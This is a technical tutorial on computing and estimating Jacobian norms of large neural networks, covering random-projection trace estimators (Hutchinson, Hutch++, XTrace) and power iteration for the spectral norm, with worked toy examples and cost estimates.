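# Computing and normalizing Jacobian-based measures of input sensitivity in large neural networks

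## What the input-output Jacobian measures and why it is costly to compute

The input-output Jacobian of a neural network is the matrix of partial derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. Each entry gives the rate at which one output changes as one input changes, near a particular input to the network, so the overall size of the matrix measures how sensitive the network is there. Researchers use this measure to study robustness, such as whether a barely visible change to an image can flip its label, and generalization, which is performance on data from outside the training set. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) ties both properties to input sensitivity. Researchers also use the measure to compare trained networks, on the idea that a less sensitive function is in some sense simpler.

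### The matrix and its two norms

A network f maps d inputs to C outputs. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixel values and the network produces one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one, using p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_k exp(z_k). Either the logits or the probabilities can serve as the outputs of f, and the definitions are the same for both.

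The Jacobian J at an input x has C rows and d columns, with entries J_ij = ∂f_i/∂x_j. For a small change δ to the input, f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. If all the other layers are linear, such a network is piecewise linear, and the approximation is exact as long as x + δ stays in the same linear piece as x.

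J stretches some input directions more than others. It always maps some set of perpendicular input directions to perpendicular output directions, and the factors by which it stretches them are its singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

For example, suppose a toy network has three inputs and three logits, passes each input through a ReLU, and multiplies the results by 3, 1 and 1, respectively. Wherever all three inputs are positive, J = diag(3, 1, 1), the matrix with those numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its singular values are 3, 1 and 1. If the third input is negative instead, J becomes diag(3, 1, 0), because the Jacobian depends on the input as well as the network.

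The Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or equivalently of the squared singular values. Adding noise to the input brings out its meaning. Let Δx be Gaussian noise, independent across coordinates, with mean zero and a small variance ε in each. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, derive the expected squared change in the output as follows. Output i changes by about Σ_j J_ij Δx_j. Squaring this sum gives products J_ij J_ik Δx_j Δx_k, and on average every product with j ≠ k vanishes, because the noise in one coordinate is independent of the noise in another. That leaves ε Σ_j J_ij² for output i. Adding up over the outputs gives

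E‖f(x + Δx) − f(x)‖² ≈ ε‖J‖_F²

For the toy network, ‖J‖_F = √(9 + 1 + 1) = √11 ≈ 3.32, so noise of variance 0.01 per input produces an expected squared change of 0.11 in the logits.

The spectral norm ‖J‖₂ is the largest singular value of J, the largest factor by which the network can stretch a small input change. In the toy network it is 3, reached by changing only the first input. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change within a small region. For a smooth network, it approaches ‖J‖₂ as the region shrinks around x.

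(There is a far cheaper way to bound a Lipschitz constant, which is to multiply together the spectral norms of the individual layers. No Jacobian of the whole network is necessary. Unfortunately the bound can be useless. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, computed it for ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and got a value some 40 orders of magnitude above the largest ‖J‖₂ they found on actual images.)

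The average-case (Frobenius) norm, 3.32, is larger than the worst-case norm, 3, because it sums over directions without dividing by their number. For a random input direction of length one, the mean squared stretch is ‖J‖_F²/d, here 11/3, so a typical stretch is about 1.91.

The two norms constrain each other:

‖J‖₂ ≤ ‖J‖_F ≤ √r ‖J‖₂

where r is the number of nonzero singular values, which is at most the smaller of C and d. The norms coincide when J responds to one direction only, and they are furthest apart when all r singular values are equal. The squared ratio ‖J‖_F²/‖J‖₂², known as the stable rank, is therefore a rough count of the directions that matter. For diag(3, 1, 1) it is 11/9, or about 1.2. For diag(2, 2, 2) it is 3.

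The choice of norm can change which of those two matrices counts as more sensitive. The matrix diag(2, 2, 2) is the more sensitive by the Frobenius norm, which is 3.46, but the less sensitive by the spectral norm, 2 against 3. The Frobenius norm is often used in place of the spectral norm because the two are always within a constant factor of each other, but with 1,000 classes that factor can be as large as √1000, about 32.

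*Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) compares the Jacobian singular values of several image encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector of features. Barlow Twins has nearly equal singular values, so it is about equally sensitive in many directions. The singular values of CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE fall off fast, with most of the sensitivity in a few directions. The two norms may therefore rank these encoders differently.

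### From a training penalty to a measure of complexity

The idea began as a training method called "double backpropagation", which Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed in 1991. It adds to the training loss a penalty on the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. Because the loss is a single number, its Jacobian has only one row. According to *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori, 2017), Drucker and LeCun had to derive the gradients by hand and could test the method only on networks with two hidden layers. Others rediscovered the idea several times over the following decades, and by 2017 some were penalizing the Frobenius norm of the full Jacobian of the network's outputs, which has one row per class.

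Novak and colleagues used the Jacobian norm after training as an indicator of the complexity of the function each network had learned. They trained thousands of fully connected networks on four image datasets, mostly keeping only those that fit their training data perfectly, and averaged the norm over test images. Networks with a lower norm tended to generalize better. Training on random labels raised the norm, and data augmentation (adding shifted copies of the images) lowered it. The norm was also smaller near the training data than far from it. The link between the norm and generalization is a correlation across many networks, tested only on image classification. The study was limited to fully connected networks because the norm takes so much computation to calculate.

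Comparing models by their Jacobian norms requires choosing the outputs (Novak and colleagues used probabilities), the norm, the units of the inputs, the set of inputs, and a way to combine the norms at those inputs into one number. Novak and colleagues average Frobenius norms over test images, while Khromov and Singh mostly use the largest spectral norm over training images. These two procedures could rank the same pair of networks in opposite orders even if both are carried out correctly.

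### Multiplying by J without forming it

Software for training neural networks works with products of J and a vector, and never needs the matrix J itself. Two kinds of product are enough for everything that follows. Blondel and Roulet (2024) describe both in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* for a network that is a chain of K layers. By the chain rule, J is a product of layer Jacobians, J = J_K ⋯ J₂J₁. Applying these matrices to a vector one after another takes much less computation than multiplying them together.

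A Jacobian-vector product (JVP) is Jv, for a vector v in input space:

1. Set t₀ = v.
2. Run the network forward. At each layer k, along with the usual activations, compute t_k = J_k t_{k−1}.
3. After the last layer, t_K = Jv, the rate at which the outputs change as the input moves along v.

Forward-mode differentiation can discard each layer's values as soon as the next layer is computed, so it needs only about twice the memory of evaluating the network alone.

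A vector-Jacobian product (VJP) is uᵀJ, for a vector u in output space:

1. Run the network forward and store the activations of every layer.
2. Set r_K = u.
3. Go back from the last layer to the first, computing r_{k−1} = J_kᵀ r_k.
4. At the end, r₀ holds the entries of uᵀJ.

This is ordinary backpropagation. The result equals the gradient of the scalar u·f(x), so in practice one weights the logits by the entries of u, sums them, and uses an automatic differentiation library to compute the gradient of the sum with respect to the input.

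For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = A₂σ(A₁x + b₁) + b₂, the JVP computes A₁v, multiplies it entry by entry by the slopes σ′(A₁x + b₁), and applies A₂. The VJP computes A₂ᵀu, multiplies it by the same slopes, and applies A₁ᵀ. In the toy network, A₁ is the identity, A₂ is diag(3, 1, 1), and the slopes are all 1 when the inputs are positive. For such inputs, v = (1, 1, 1) gives the JVP (3, 1, 1), and u = (1, 0, 0) gives the VJP (3, 0, 0), which is the first row of J.

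Blondel and Roulet estimate that either product takes roughly twice as much computation as running the network once. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a higher figure for a reverse-mode gradient, four or five times the computation needed to evaluate the function. The VJP also needs memory that grows with the depth of the network, because it stores all the activations. However, one stored forward pass can be reused for any number of backward passes at the same input, which helps a good deal when recovering many rows of the Jacobian.

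### What the exact matrix costs

With a one-hot vector, a JVP gives one column of J and a VJP gives one row. Computing J exactly therefore takes either d forward-mode passes or C backward passes, and it makes sense to use whichever mode needs fewer.

For classifiers of ordinary photographs, that means using backward passes. ImageNet classifiers usually have 1,000 classes and take images of 224 × 224 pixels in three colors, so J is 1,000 by 150,528. Computing it for one image takes 1,000 backward passes, and storing it takes about 600 megabytes at four bytes per entry. This is manageable for one image, but ImageNet's training set has about 1.2 million. Khromov and Singh compare this with training a ResNet50 for 90 epochs, which takes about 106,000 gradient steps on batches of 1,024 images. They conclude that evaluating the Jacobians at a single checkpoint takes almost as much computation as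 the whole training run.

At one backward pass per class, computing the Jacobians takes 1.2 billion single-image passes, about eleven times the 109 million used in training. Each training pass does more work, since it includes a forward pass and also computes gradients for the weights. But even if a training pass takes three times as much compute, the Jacobians still take nearly four times as much as training. Khromov and Singh reduce the work by using a random subset of 200,000 images for ResNet50 and 50,000 for a vision transformer.

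The Jacobian is much harder to compute for language models. Their input is text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and one cannot differentiate with respect to a token. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) adopts the usual solution of differentiating with respect to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. The model outputs a logit for every entry in the vocabulary at every position in the text.

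*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives the dimensions of a recent family of open models. The largest has 375 billion parameters, a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens and embeddings of 6,144 numbers, and the team pre-trained it on sequences of 8,192 tokens. The sizes follow by multiplication:

| Jacobian at one input | Rows | Columns | Fewest passes, taking J row by row or column by column |
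|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier, all logits | 1,000 | 150,528 | 1,000 backward |
| Largest K2-Horizon model, logits at the last position | 250,624 | 50.3 million | 250,624 backward |
| Largest K2-Horizon model, logits at all positions | 2.05 billion | 50.3 million | 50.3 million forward-mode |

The full Jacobian for one sequence has about 10¹⁷ entries. Nearly half of them are zero, because a token cannot affect the logits at earlier positions, but that still leaves about 5 × 10¹⁶ to compute.

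Computing the full matrix row by row takes 2.05 billion backward passes over up to 8,192 tokens each. Each pass covers only the tokens up to the position it starts from, so the average length is half the maximum and the total is about 8.4 trillion tokens. The model's entire pre-training run covered 15.1 trillion. Since a training pass takes about three times as much compute per token, the exact Jacobian for a single text would take roughly a fifth of the compute of pre-training. Forward mode takes less compute because the matrix has fewer columns than rows, but 50 million passes through a 375-billion-parameter model are still impractical for any study that needs more than one text.

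Some of this computation can be avoided without any approximation. The last step of a language model is linear: the logits at each position are W_U h, where h is the final hidden state and W_U is a fixed matrix. Kalle, Ouerfelli and colleagues (2026) use this in *Complete-SVD*, which presents a method for compressing language models that requires Jacobians of the logits with respect to an inner layer. They note that computing these naively takes tens of millions of backward passes per sequence for Llama 2-7B. But if J_h is the Jacobian of the hidden state, then J = W_U J_h, and ‖J‖_F² is the trace of J_hᵀ(W_UᵀW_U)J_h. W_UᵀW_U needs computing only once, and the number of backward passes per position is then the width of the hidden state rather than the size of the vocabulary. That is about 31 times fewer passes for Llama 3-8B. For the largest K2-Horizon model it would be about 41 times fewer,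 reducing 2.05 billion passes to 50.3 million, the same as forward mode.

Restricting the outputs to the last position saves more computation, and is enough for somebody who cares only about the next token. With the same trick, the exact Jacobian for the largest K2-Horizon model then takes 6,144 backward passes per text, which is slow but possible for a handful of texts. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation in another way. They compute Jacobians of four open models from a layer halfway through the network to the final layer, so each matrix is only as wide and as tall as the hidden state. These Jacobians leave out what the earlier layers do to a change in the input.

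For most purposes, researchers compute Jacobian-vector products (JVPs) and vector-Jacobian products (VJPs) instead of the full matrix. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), for example, studies how changes to a language model's internal activations affect its logits, and computes everything from JVPs and VJPs without constructing the Jacobian. A norm is a single number, and a few well-chosen products are often enough to estimate it.

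## Estimating the Frobenius norm with random projections

One backward pass from a random combination of the outputs gives an estimate of ‖J‖_F² that is right on average. The estimate relies on the fact that ‖J‖_F² is the trace of JJᵀ, a matrix with one row and one column per output. The i-th diagonal entry of JJᵀ is the squared length of the i-th row of J. The trace is the sum of these diagonal entries, so it equals the sum of all the squared entries of J, which gives tr(JJᵀ) = ‖J‖_F².

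Now draw a random vector u with one entry per output, such that each entry has a mean square of one and the product of any two different entries averages to zero. In matrix form these conditions are E[uuᵀ] = I, the identity matrix. The VJP uᵀJ has squared length

‖uᵀJ‖² = uᵀJJᵀu = Σ_i Σ_j u_i u_j (JJᵀ)_ij

On average the terms with i ≠ j vanish and each u_i² becomes one, which leaves only the diagonal:

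E‖uᵀJ‖² = tr(JJᵀ) = ‖J‖_F²

This is the same argument that linked input noise to the Frobenius norm, with the randomness moved to the outputs.

*XTrace* (Epperly, Tropp and Webber, 2023) credits this method to Girard, who wanted a fast way to decide how strongly to smooth a curve fitted to data. Hutchinson later suggested filling the vector with random signs, and the method is now usually called the Hutchinson estimator. Varga and colleagues applied it to the Jacobian of a network's logits in 2017.

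### The algorithm

For one input x and K projections:

1. Run the network forward on x and store the activations.
2. Draw u, for example with independent standard normal entries.
3. Backpropagate from the single number u·f(x) to the input. The gradient is uᵀJ.
4. Record the squared length of the gradient.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with a fresh u until there are K values, and average them.

Each random projection takes one backward pass. Computing the exact Jacobian takes 1,000 passes for an ImageNet classifier and 6,144 for the last-position logits of the largest K2-Horizon model, even if we reduce the number of passes by working through the hidden state.

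A single backward pass can also compute the VJPs for a whole batch. If we draw a vector u for each image and differentiate the sum of u·f(x) over the batch, the gradient with respect to each image is that image's own VJP, provided that no image affects another's outputs (batch normalization in training mode breaks this). It is better to draw a separate u for each image. The code that Varga and colleagues printed instead uses the same u for every image in the batch. Each estimate is still right on average, but the errors tend to go in the same direction across similar images, so averaging over the batch removes less of the noise.

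The input-side version draws random vectors v with one entry per input, again with E[vvᵀ] = I, computes each Jv with a JVP, and averages ‖Jv‖². It has the same mean, because tr(JᵀJ) also equals the sum of the squared entries of J. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry et al., 2026) gives both versions but uses the output side in practice, because training has already stored the forward pass that the VJP needs, whereas the JVP routine in its software runs the network forward again. The paper uses the estimate as a training penalty to speed up "grokking", a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. On MNIST handwritten digits, the penalty reduced the average wait for this jump from 2,070 epochs to 329.

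Projecting on the input side, unlike projecting on the output side, lets one exclude a chosen direction from the sensitivity measure by removing v's component along it. Walker and colleagues exclude the direction of x, which for an image means ignoring changes in overall contrast.

The squared entries of Jv also estimate the squared lengths of the rows of J, one for each output, and the squared entries of uᵀJ estimate those of the columns, one for each input. A few JVPs therefore give a rough estimate of every logit's sensitivity. *Make the Most of What You Have* (Epperly, 2025) develops more accurate estimators of row lengths and lists Jacobians among the matrices available only through matrix-vector products.

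### A missing factor of C

In *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) draw u from the unit sphere, so it has a random direction and length one. Its entries then have a mean square of 1/C instead of one, so the squared length of the VJP averages ‖J‖_F²/C and has to be multiplied by C to estimate ‖J‖_F².

Hoffman and colleagues include the factor of C, the number of classes, in the identity they derive and in their pseudocode, but they omit it from the formula printed between the two for averaging several projections. That formula gives a squared norm that is too small by a factor of C and a norm that is too small by a factor of √C, which is about 3.2 for ten classes and 32 for 1,000.

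The slip is harmless in a training penalty, since it only rescales the penalty's weight. It also doesn't change the ranking of two networks with the same number of outputs. But in a comparison between a 10-class and a 1,000-class network, it understates the 1,000-class network's relative sensitivity by a factor of ten.

Varga and colleagues introduce a similar ambiguity by dividing the random vector by √C in one definition of their penalty but not in another or in their code. Any implementation is therefore worth checking on a network with a single linear layer. The Jacobian of that network is the weight matrix, so the average estimate should match the sum of the squared weights.

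### How noisy a projection is

The choice of random vector does not affect the mean, but it does affect the variance.

Take Gaussian vectors first. A standard normal vector has the same distribution after any rotation, so one can describe u by its components g_k along the output directions that belong to the singular values. These components are again independent standard normals, and ‖uᵀJ‖² = Σ_k σ_k² g_k². The square of a standard normal has variance 2, which gives

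Var(Gaussian) = 2 Σ_k σ_k⁴

for one projection, and 1/K of that for the average of K. The formula is the same on the input side, because J and Jᵀ have the same nonzero singular values.

Dividing by the squared mean gives the relative variance, 2 Σσ_k⁴ / (Σσ_k²)². It reaches its maximum of 2 when J has rank one, and it is at most 2 divided by the stable rank, ‖J‖_F²/‖J‖₂². Fewer random vectors are therefore needed when a network's sensitivity is spread over many directions, because each vector samples all of them at once.

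For vectors from the unit sphere, with the factor C in place, Hoffman and colleagues derive

Var(sphere) = (2C Σσ_k⁴ − 2‖J‖_F⁴) / (C + 2)

This variance is always less than the Gaussian variance, because the random length of a Gaussian vector adds noise. Hoffman and colleagues also show that the relative variance cannot exceed 2(C − 1)/(C + 2) for any network. The bound is 1.5 for ten classes and 1.99 for 1,000, so with many classes, sampling from the sphere reduces the worst-case variance only slightly. On the input side, d replaces C in these formulas. With 150,528 pixel values, the worst case is practically the same as for Gaussian vectors.

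Random signs behave differently. If every entry of u is +1 or −1 with equal probability, then u_i² is always exactly one, and the diagonal of JJᵀ contributes no noise at all. All the variance comes from the off-diagonal entries:

Var(signs) = 2 Σ_{i≠j} (JJᵀ)_ij²

These entries are the inner products between the gradients of different outputs. The variance now depends on which outputs one uses as well as on the singular values.

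For the toy Jacobian diag(3, 1, 1), the squared Frobenius norm is 11. The fourth powers of the singular values sum to 81 + 1 + 1 = 83, so the estimator's variance with Gaussian vectors is 2 × 83 = 166. With vectors drawn uniformly from the sphere, the variance is (6 × 83 − 2 × 121)/5 = 51.2. With random sign vectors, it is zero, because JJᵀ = diag(9, 1, 1) has no nonzero off-diagonal entries and every sign vector therefore gives exactly 11.

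The sign-vector estimate can stop being exact when the output basis changes. Replacing the first two outputs by their difference and sum, each divided by √2, rotates the output space by 45 degrees. The singular values stay the same, but JJᵀ now has 5, 5 and 1 on the diagonal and an off-diagonal entry of 4 between the first two outputs. A sign vector then gives 11 + 8 = 19 if its first two signs agree and 11 − 8 = 3 if they differ, so the variance is 64.

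| Random vector | Variance for diag(3, 1, 1) | Variance after rotating the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 166 | 166 |
| Unit sphere, with the factor C | 51.2 | 51.2 |
| Random signs | 0 | 64 |
| One random row, scaled by √C | 128 | 32 |

Varga and colleagues also considered picking one output at random and scaling up its gradient, as shown in the last line of the table. This works well when all the rows of the Jacobian have similar lengths. But if one row out of 1,000 holds all the sensitivity, the estimate is zero 999 times out of 1,000 and its relative variance is 999, while the relative variance of the other three methods never exceeds 2.

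Random sign vectors never give a higher variance than Gaussian vectors, because their variance is the same sum with some terms removed. Whether they give a lower variance than vectors drawn uniformly from a sphere depends on the output basis. Averaged over all rotations of the outputs, the two variances are equal, because a randomly rotated sign vector is a uniformly random point on a sphere of radius √C.

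A classifier's logits are not in a random basis. Walker and colleagues prove that, for data sparse enough that a network can fit each example independently, and under a limit on the size of the Jacobian and offset, the best classifier has a rank-one Jacobian at each training point, with every row a multiple of the input. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the correct class's row is C − 1 times as long as any other and points the opposite way. For ten classes, this Jacobian gives relative variances of 2 for Gaussian vectors, 1.5 for the sphere and 0.38 for signs. For 1,000 classes, the relative variance for signs falls to 0.004, because almost all of the norm is in one diagonal entry of JJᵀ. Signs lose this advantage on the input side, because an image spreads the same sensitivity over thousands of pixels.

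Real networks only approach this ideal, so the figures are a reason to prefer sign vectors on the output side but can't be used to predict their error. The theorem also bears on Hoffman and colleagues' speculation that with many classes the variance might shrink further than their bound suggests. For sphere vectors, that requires many singular values of comparable size, so adding classes will not help if training drives Jacobians toward rank one.

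Estimating the norm at a single input with a relative standard deviation of 10% requires a relative standard deviation of about 20% on the squared norm, or a relative variance of 0.04. With Gaussian vectors, this takes 2/0.04 = 50 projections for a rank-one J and at most five for a J with stable rank 10. Random projections therefore save many backward passes for an ImageNet classifier, but none for a network with ten outputs, where ten backward passes give the exact norm.

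### The bias from taking a square root

The estimator is unbiased for the squared norm. Varga and colleagues call it unbiased for the norm, but their proof is for the square. The square root of a noisy estimate is too low on average, because an overestimate raises the square root by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. In the rotated toy example, the sign estimates of 3 and 19 have square roots of 1.73 and 4.36, which average 3.05, about 8% below the true norm of 3.32.

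The worst case for Gaussian vectors is again a rank-one J. A single projection then has length ‖J‖_F |g|, where g is a standard normal. The mean of |g| is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, so the estimated norm is about 20% too low on average. Averaging over more inputs does not remove this bias, because it is the same for every input.

The bias depends on the singular values, so it can distort comparisons between networks. With ten equal singular values instead of one, a single projection is only about 2.5% low. Suppose network A has a norm of 11 and rank-one Jacobians, while network B has a norm of 10 and ten equal singular values. With one projection per input, the estimates are about 8.8 for A and 9.8 for B, so B wrongly appears more sensitive.

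The remedy is to average the squared lengths before taking the square root. For a rank-one J, the remaining bias with K projections is roughly 1/(4K), or 2.5% with ten projections. The order matters when reproducing the measure of Novak and colleagues, who averaged the norm itself over test images. Their measure requires a square root for every image. Using the root-mean-square over images instead avoids the problem, and one projection per image is then enough. Averaging logarithms is worse than averaging norms. With one Gaussian projection and rank-one Jacobians, the geometric mean of the norms is 47% too low.

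### The evidence from training

The best-known test of the estimator measured its effect on training rather than its accuracy at individual inputs. Hoffman and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with a penalty on ‖J‖_F². They computed the penalty exactly in some runs and estimated it with one or three random projections in others. Over five runs of each, the three methods gave nearly the same test accuracy and Jacobian norm throughout training. The penalty reduced the average norm on test images from 32.9 to 1.1, while accuracy stayed at about 99%.

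With one projection, training this network took about 1.3 times as long as usual. The largest increase Hoffman and colleagues saw was a factor of two, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Computing the exact penalty takes one backward pass per class, so some earlier researchers penalized each layer separately instead. Using random projections, Hoffman and colleagues applied the full penalty on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

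It is not surprising that one projection was enough here, because each training step averaged over 100 images with independent random vectors. That averaging alone reduces the error about tenfold, and there were 150,000 steps. An estimate of the norm at a single image lacks this averaging. With a rank-one Jacobian and a Gaussian vector, an estimate from one projection falls below half the true squared norm slightly more than half the time.

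### Hutch++ and XTrace

The error falls as 1/√K, so making the estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many passes. *Hutch++* (Meyer, Musco and colleagues, 2021) improves on this rate. The variance depends on the fourth powers of the singular values, so most of it usually comes from the few largest. The method approximately finds the directions corresponding to those values, computes their contribution exactly, and uses random projections only for the remainder.

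Applied to JJᵀ, the method works as follows:

1. Draw q random vectors s in output space and compute JJᵀs for each, with a VJP followed by a JVP. Multiplying by JJᵀ stretches a vector most along the output directions with the largest singular values, so the results lean toward those directions.
2. Turn the q results into perpendicular vectors of length one, b₁ to b_q.
3. Compute the VJP of each b and add up the squared lengths. This is exactly the part of ‖J‖_F² that lies in those directions.
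4. Draw q new random vectors, subtract their components along the b's, and average the squared lengths of their VJPs. Add this to the result of step 3.

For a general matrix, steps 1, 3 and 4 each take q products with the full matrix. For JJᵀ, each product in step 1 takes a VJP and a JVP. Steps 3 and 4 need only the length of Jᵀv for each vector v, which takes one VJP. The total is 4q passes.

In the toy example, let q = 1 and let s be any sign vector, say (1, 1, 1). Then JJᵀs = (9, 1, 1), which already points mostly along the first output. Step 3 accounts for 8.81 of the total of 11. With a Gaussian vector in step 4, the estimate of the remaining 2.19 has a variance of 4.8. Four ordinary Gaussian projections take the same number of passes and have a variance of 166/4 = 41.5. (With three outputs one would simply compute J, which takes three.)

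To reach a relative error of ε, the plain estimator may need a number of products proportional to 1/ε², while Hutch++ needs a number proportional to 1/ε. Meyer and colleagues prove that no method based on matrix-vector products can improve on the 1/ε rate by more than a logarithmic factor. They also cite an earlier result that methods using only the values uᵀJJᵀu cannot improve on 1/ε², so step 1 must keep the vectors themselves, not just their lengths.

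For a variant of Hutch++ with Gaussian vectors in step 1, Meyer and colleagues show that m products give a relative standard deviation of at most 4/(m − 2). Getting to 10% on the squared norm therefore takes 42 products, which for a Jacobian means 53 passes, compared with 200 for Gaussian projections in their worst case. Getting to 1% takes 503 passes, compared with 20,000. But an ImageNet classifier has only 1,000 logits, so computing its exact Jacobian takes 1,000 passes, about twice as many as Hutch++ needs for 1% and a twentieth of what Gaussian projections need.

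These guarantees are for the least favorable matrix, and actual performance depends on how fast the singular values fall. If J has rank one, JJᵀs points along the only direction J can output, so a VJP, a JVP and another VJP give the norm exactly. If the singular values are nearly equal, the b's capture little, but plain projections are already accurate. For matrices with 5,000 eigenvalues, Meyer and colleagues give a single Gaussian projection's relative error as about 89% when the k-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/k², and about 3% when it is proportional to 1/√k.

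Hutch++ uses some random vectors to find the important directions and others to measure the remainder, whereas XTrace gets more out of the same vectors by using each one for both. It leaves out one vector at a time, builds the directions b from the others, and estimates the remainder with the one left out. It then averages the results over all choices of the omitted vector. Epperly and colleagues show how to compute all these estimates from a single set of products, which for a Jacobian takes three passes per random vector.

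They also describe XNysTrace, a version for matrices with no negative eigenvalues, such as JJᵀ. Suppose the eigenvalues of JJᵀ, which are the squared singular values of J, are each α times the previous one, with α < 1. After m matrix products, the error is then roughly proportional to α^(m/3) for Hutch++, α^(m/2) for XTrace and α^m for XNysTrace. After P passes through the network, the exponents are P/4, P/3 and P/2, so XNysTrace still has the fastest-shrinking error, but by a smaller margin. XNysTrace can do badly when JJᵀ has a few large eigenvalues and a long tail of small ones.

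In experiments on matrices with 1,000 rows, Epperly and colleagues found that all of these methods were much more accurate than plain projections, except when the eigenvalues were nearly equal. In a quantum physics problem where the eigenvalues drop sharply after the 19th, ten products were enough to make the error five orders of magnitude smaller than with the plain estimator. Neural networks will rarely show such a sharp drop. The matrices in both papers come from artificial spectra, graphs, physics and similar problems, so the gain on Jacobians has yet to be measured. The falloff in singular values described earlier for CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE suggests some gain for those encoders, and much less for Barlow Twins.

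For an average over thousands of inputs, using one or a few plain projections per input is usually more efficient, because the inputs themselves vary and the noise averages out. Walker and colleagues still used the plain estimator in 2026. Hutch++ and XTrace are more useful when the value at each input matters, as when looking for the most sensitive images in a test set, and when the network has hundreds of outputs or more.

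The spread of the individual estimates shows how precise the result is. For XTrace, Epperly and colleagues compute a standard error from this spread and find that it tends to be slightly too small, because the estimates share most of their vectors. Plain projections are independent, so their standard error does not have this problem, although it is very noisy with only a few projections. One can start with a few vectors and double the number until the standard error is small enough, which never takes more than about twice the number needed.

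## Estimating the spectral norm with power iteration

The spectral norm ‖J‖₂ is the largest factor by which J stretches any vector, whereas random projections average the stretch over many directions. Power iteration finds the direction of greatest stretch by repeatedly passing a vector forward through the linearized network (multiplying by J) and back (multiplying by Jᵀ).

### The algorithm

For one input x and T rounds:

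1. Draw a random vector v in input space and scale it to length one.
2. Compute Jv with a JVP.
3. Multiply the result by Jᵀ with a VJP, which gives JᵀJv.
4. Scale JᵀJv to length one and use it as the new v.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds in all, then compute Jv once more. Its length is the estimate of ‖J‖₂.

This takes 2T + 1 passes. One pass can again handle a whole batch, with a separate v for each image. With 20 rounds, an ImageNet classifier needs 41 passes per image instead of the 1,000 for an exact Jacobian, so the full training set takes about 49 million passes instead of 1.2 billion. (Some software has no forward mode for certain layers. The gradient of v·(Jᵀu) with respect to u is Jv, so two backward passes can stand in for a JVP.)

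The starting vector has components c₁, c₂, … along the Jacobian's right singular vectors. The JVP multiplies the k-th component by σ_k, and the VJP multiplies it by σ_k again. After T rounds the components are proportional to c_k σ_k^(2T), so the one with the largest singular value dominates.

The toy Jacobian diag(3, 1, 1) has spectral norm 3. If power iteration starts from a vector v with equal weight on the three inputs, the first estimate is 1.915, the typical factor by which this Jacobian stretches a random direction. After one iteration, v is proportional to (9, 1, 1) and the estimate is 2.968. After two, v is proportional to (81, 1, 1) and the estimate is 2.9996.

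In general the squared estimate after T rounds is

σ̂² = Σ_k c_k² σ_k^(4T+2) / Σ_k c_k² σ_k^(4T)

The squared estimate is a weighted average of the squared singular values, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. An unfinished run therefore underestimates the norm, and more rounds can only raise the estimate (rounding errors aside).

Each round multiplies the weight on σ₂², relative to that on σ₁², by (σ₂/σ₁)⁴, which is 1/81 in the toy example. Luo and colleagues give a slower rate, with an error proportional to (σ₂/σ₁)^T. This upper bound is valid but very pessimistic. If σ₂ is 90% of σ₁, ten rounds reduce the error to 35% of its initial size by their formula, but the relative weight on σ₂² falls to 1.5% of its initial value.

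### How a fixed number of rounds can reverse a comparison

A small gap between σ₁ and σ₂ makes the top singular vector hard to find, but it affects the estimate of the norm less. If only two singular values are large and they differ by 1%, v soon becomes a combination of their singular vectors, and the estimate is at most 1% too low.

The real trouble comes from having many singular values moderately below the largest, because together they hold most of the starting vector. Suppose network A has a largest singular value of 10 and 99 others equal to 9, while network B has a largest singular value of 9.5 and 99 others equal to 3. Starting with equal components in all 100 directions, power iteration gives:

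| Rounds | Network A (true norm 10) | Network B (true norm 9.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.02 | 7.07 |
| 2 | 9.02 | 9.46 |
| 5 | 9.08 | 9.50 |
| 10 | 9.42 | 9.50 |
| 20 | 9.98 | 9.50 |

Anyone who stops after two, five or ten rounds will wrongly conclude that A is the smoother network. Using the same number of rounds for both networks doesn't correct this, because B needs far fewer than A. Encoders such as Barlow Twins, which has nearly equal singular values, are closer to A than to B.

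The table also shows that stopping when the estimate barely changes can be premature. A's estimate changes by less than 0.1% between the first and second rounds, but it is still 10% too low.

### Bounds that need no gap

Since nobody knows the gap in advance, it is useful to have a guarantee that doesn't depend on it. One follows from the formula above. Let P = 2T + 1 be the number of passes, and let M be the power mean (Σ_k c_k² σ_k^(2P))^(1/2P). Power means rise with the exponent, and it follows that σ̂ is at least M. Dropping every term of the sum except the first makes M smaller, which leaves

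σ̂ ≥ |c₁|^(1/P) ‖J‖₂

For a random start, c₁² is about 1/n, where n is the number of directions with nonzero singular values. The first round removes all other directions. For an ImageNet classifier, n is at most 1,000, so with a typical start the estimate is at most 15% too low after ten rounds and at most 3.4% too low after 50. About 8% of random starts have a c₁ less than a tenth of the typical size. When c₁ is exactly a tenth of the typical size, these limits rise to 24% and 5.5%.

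Kuczyński and Woźniakowski proved a sharp version of this in 1992. For an n × n symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues, the average relative error after k multiplications is proportional to ln(n)/k when the spectrum is least favorable. They also showed that the Lanczos algorithm does better, with an average error at most of order (ln(n)/k)².

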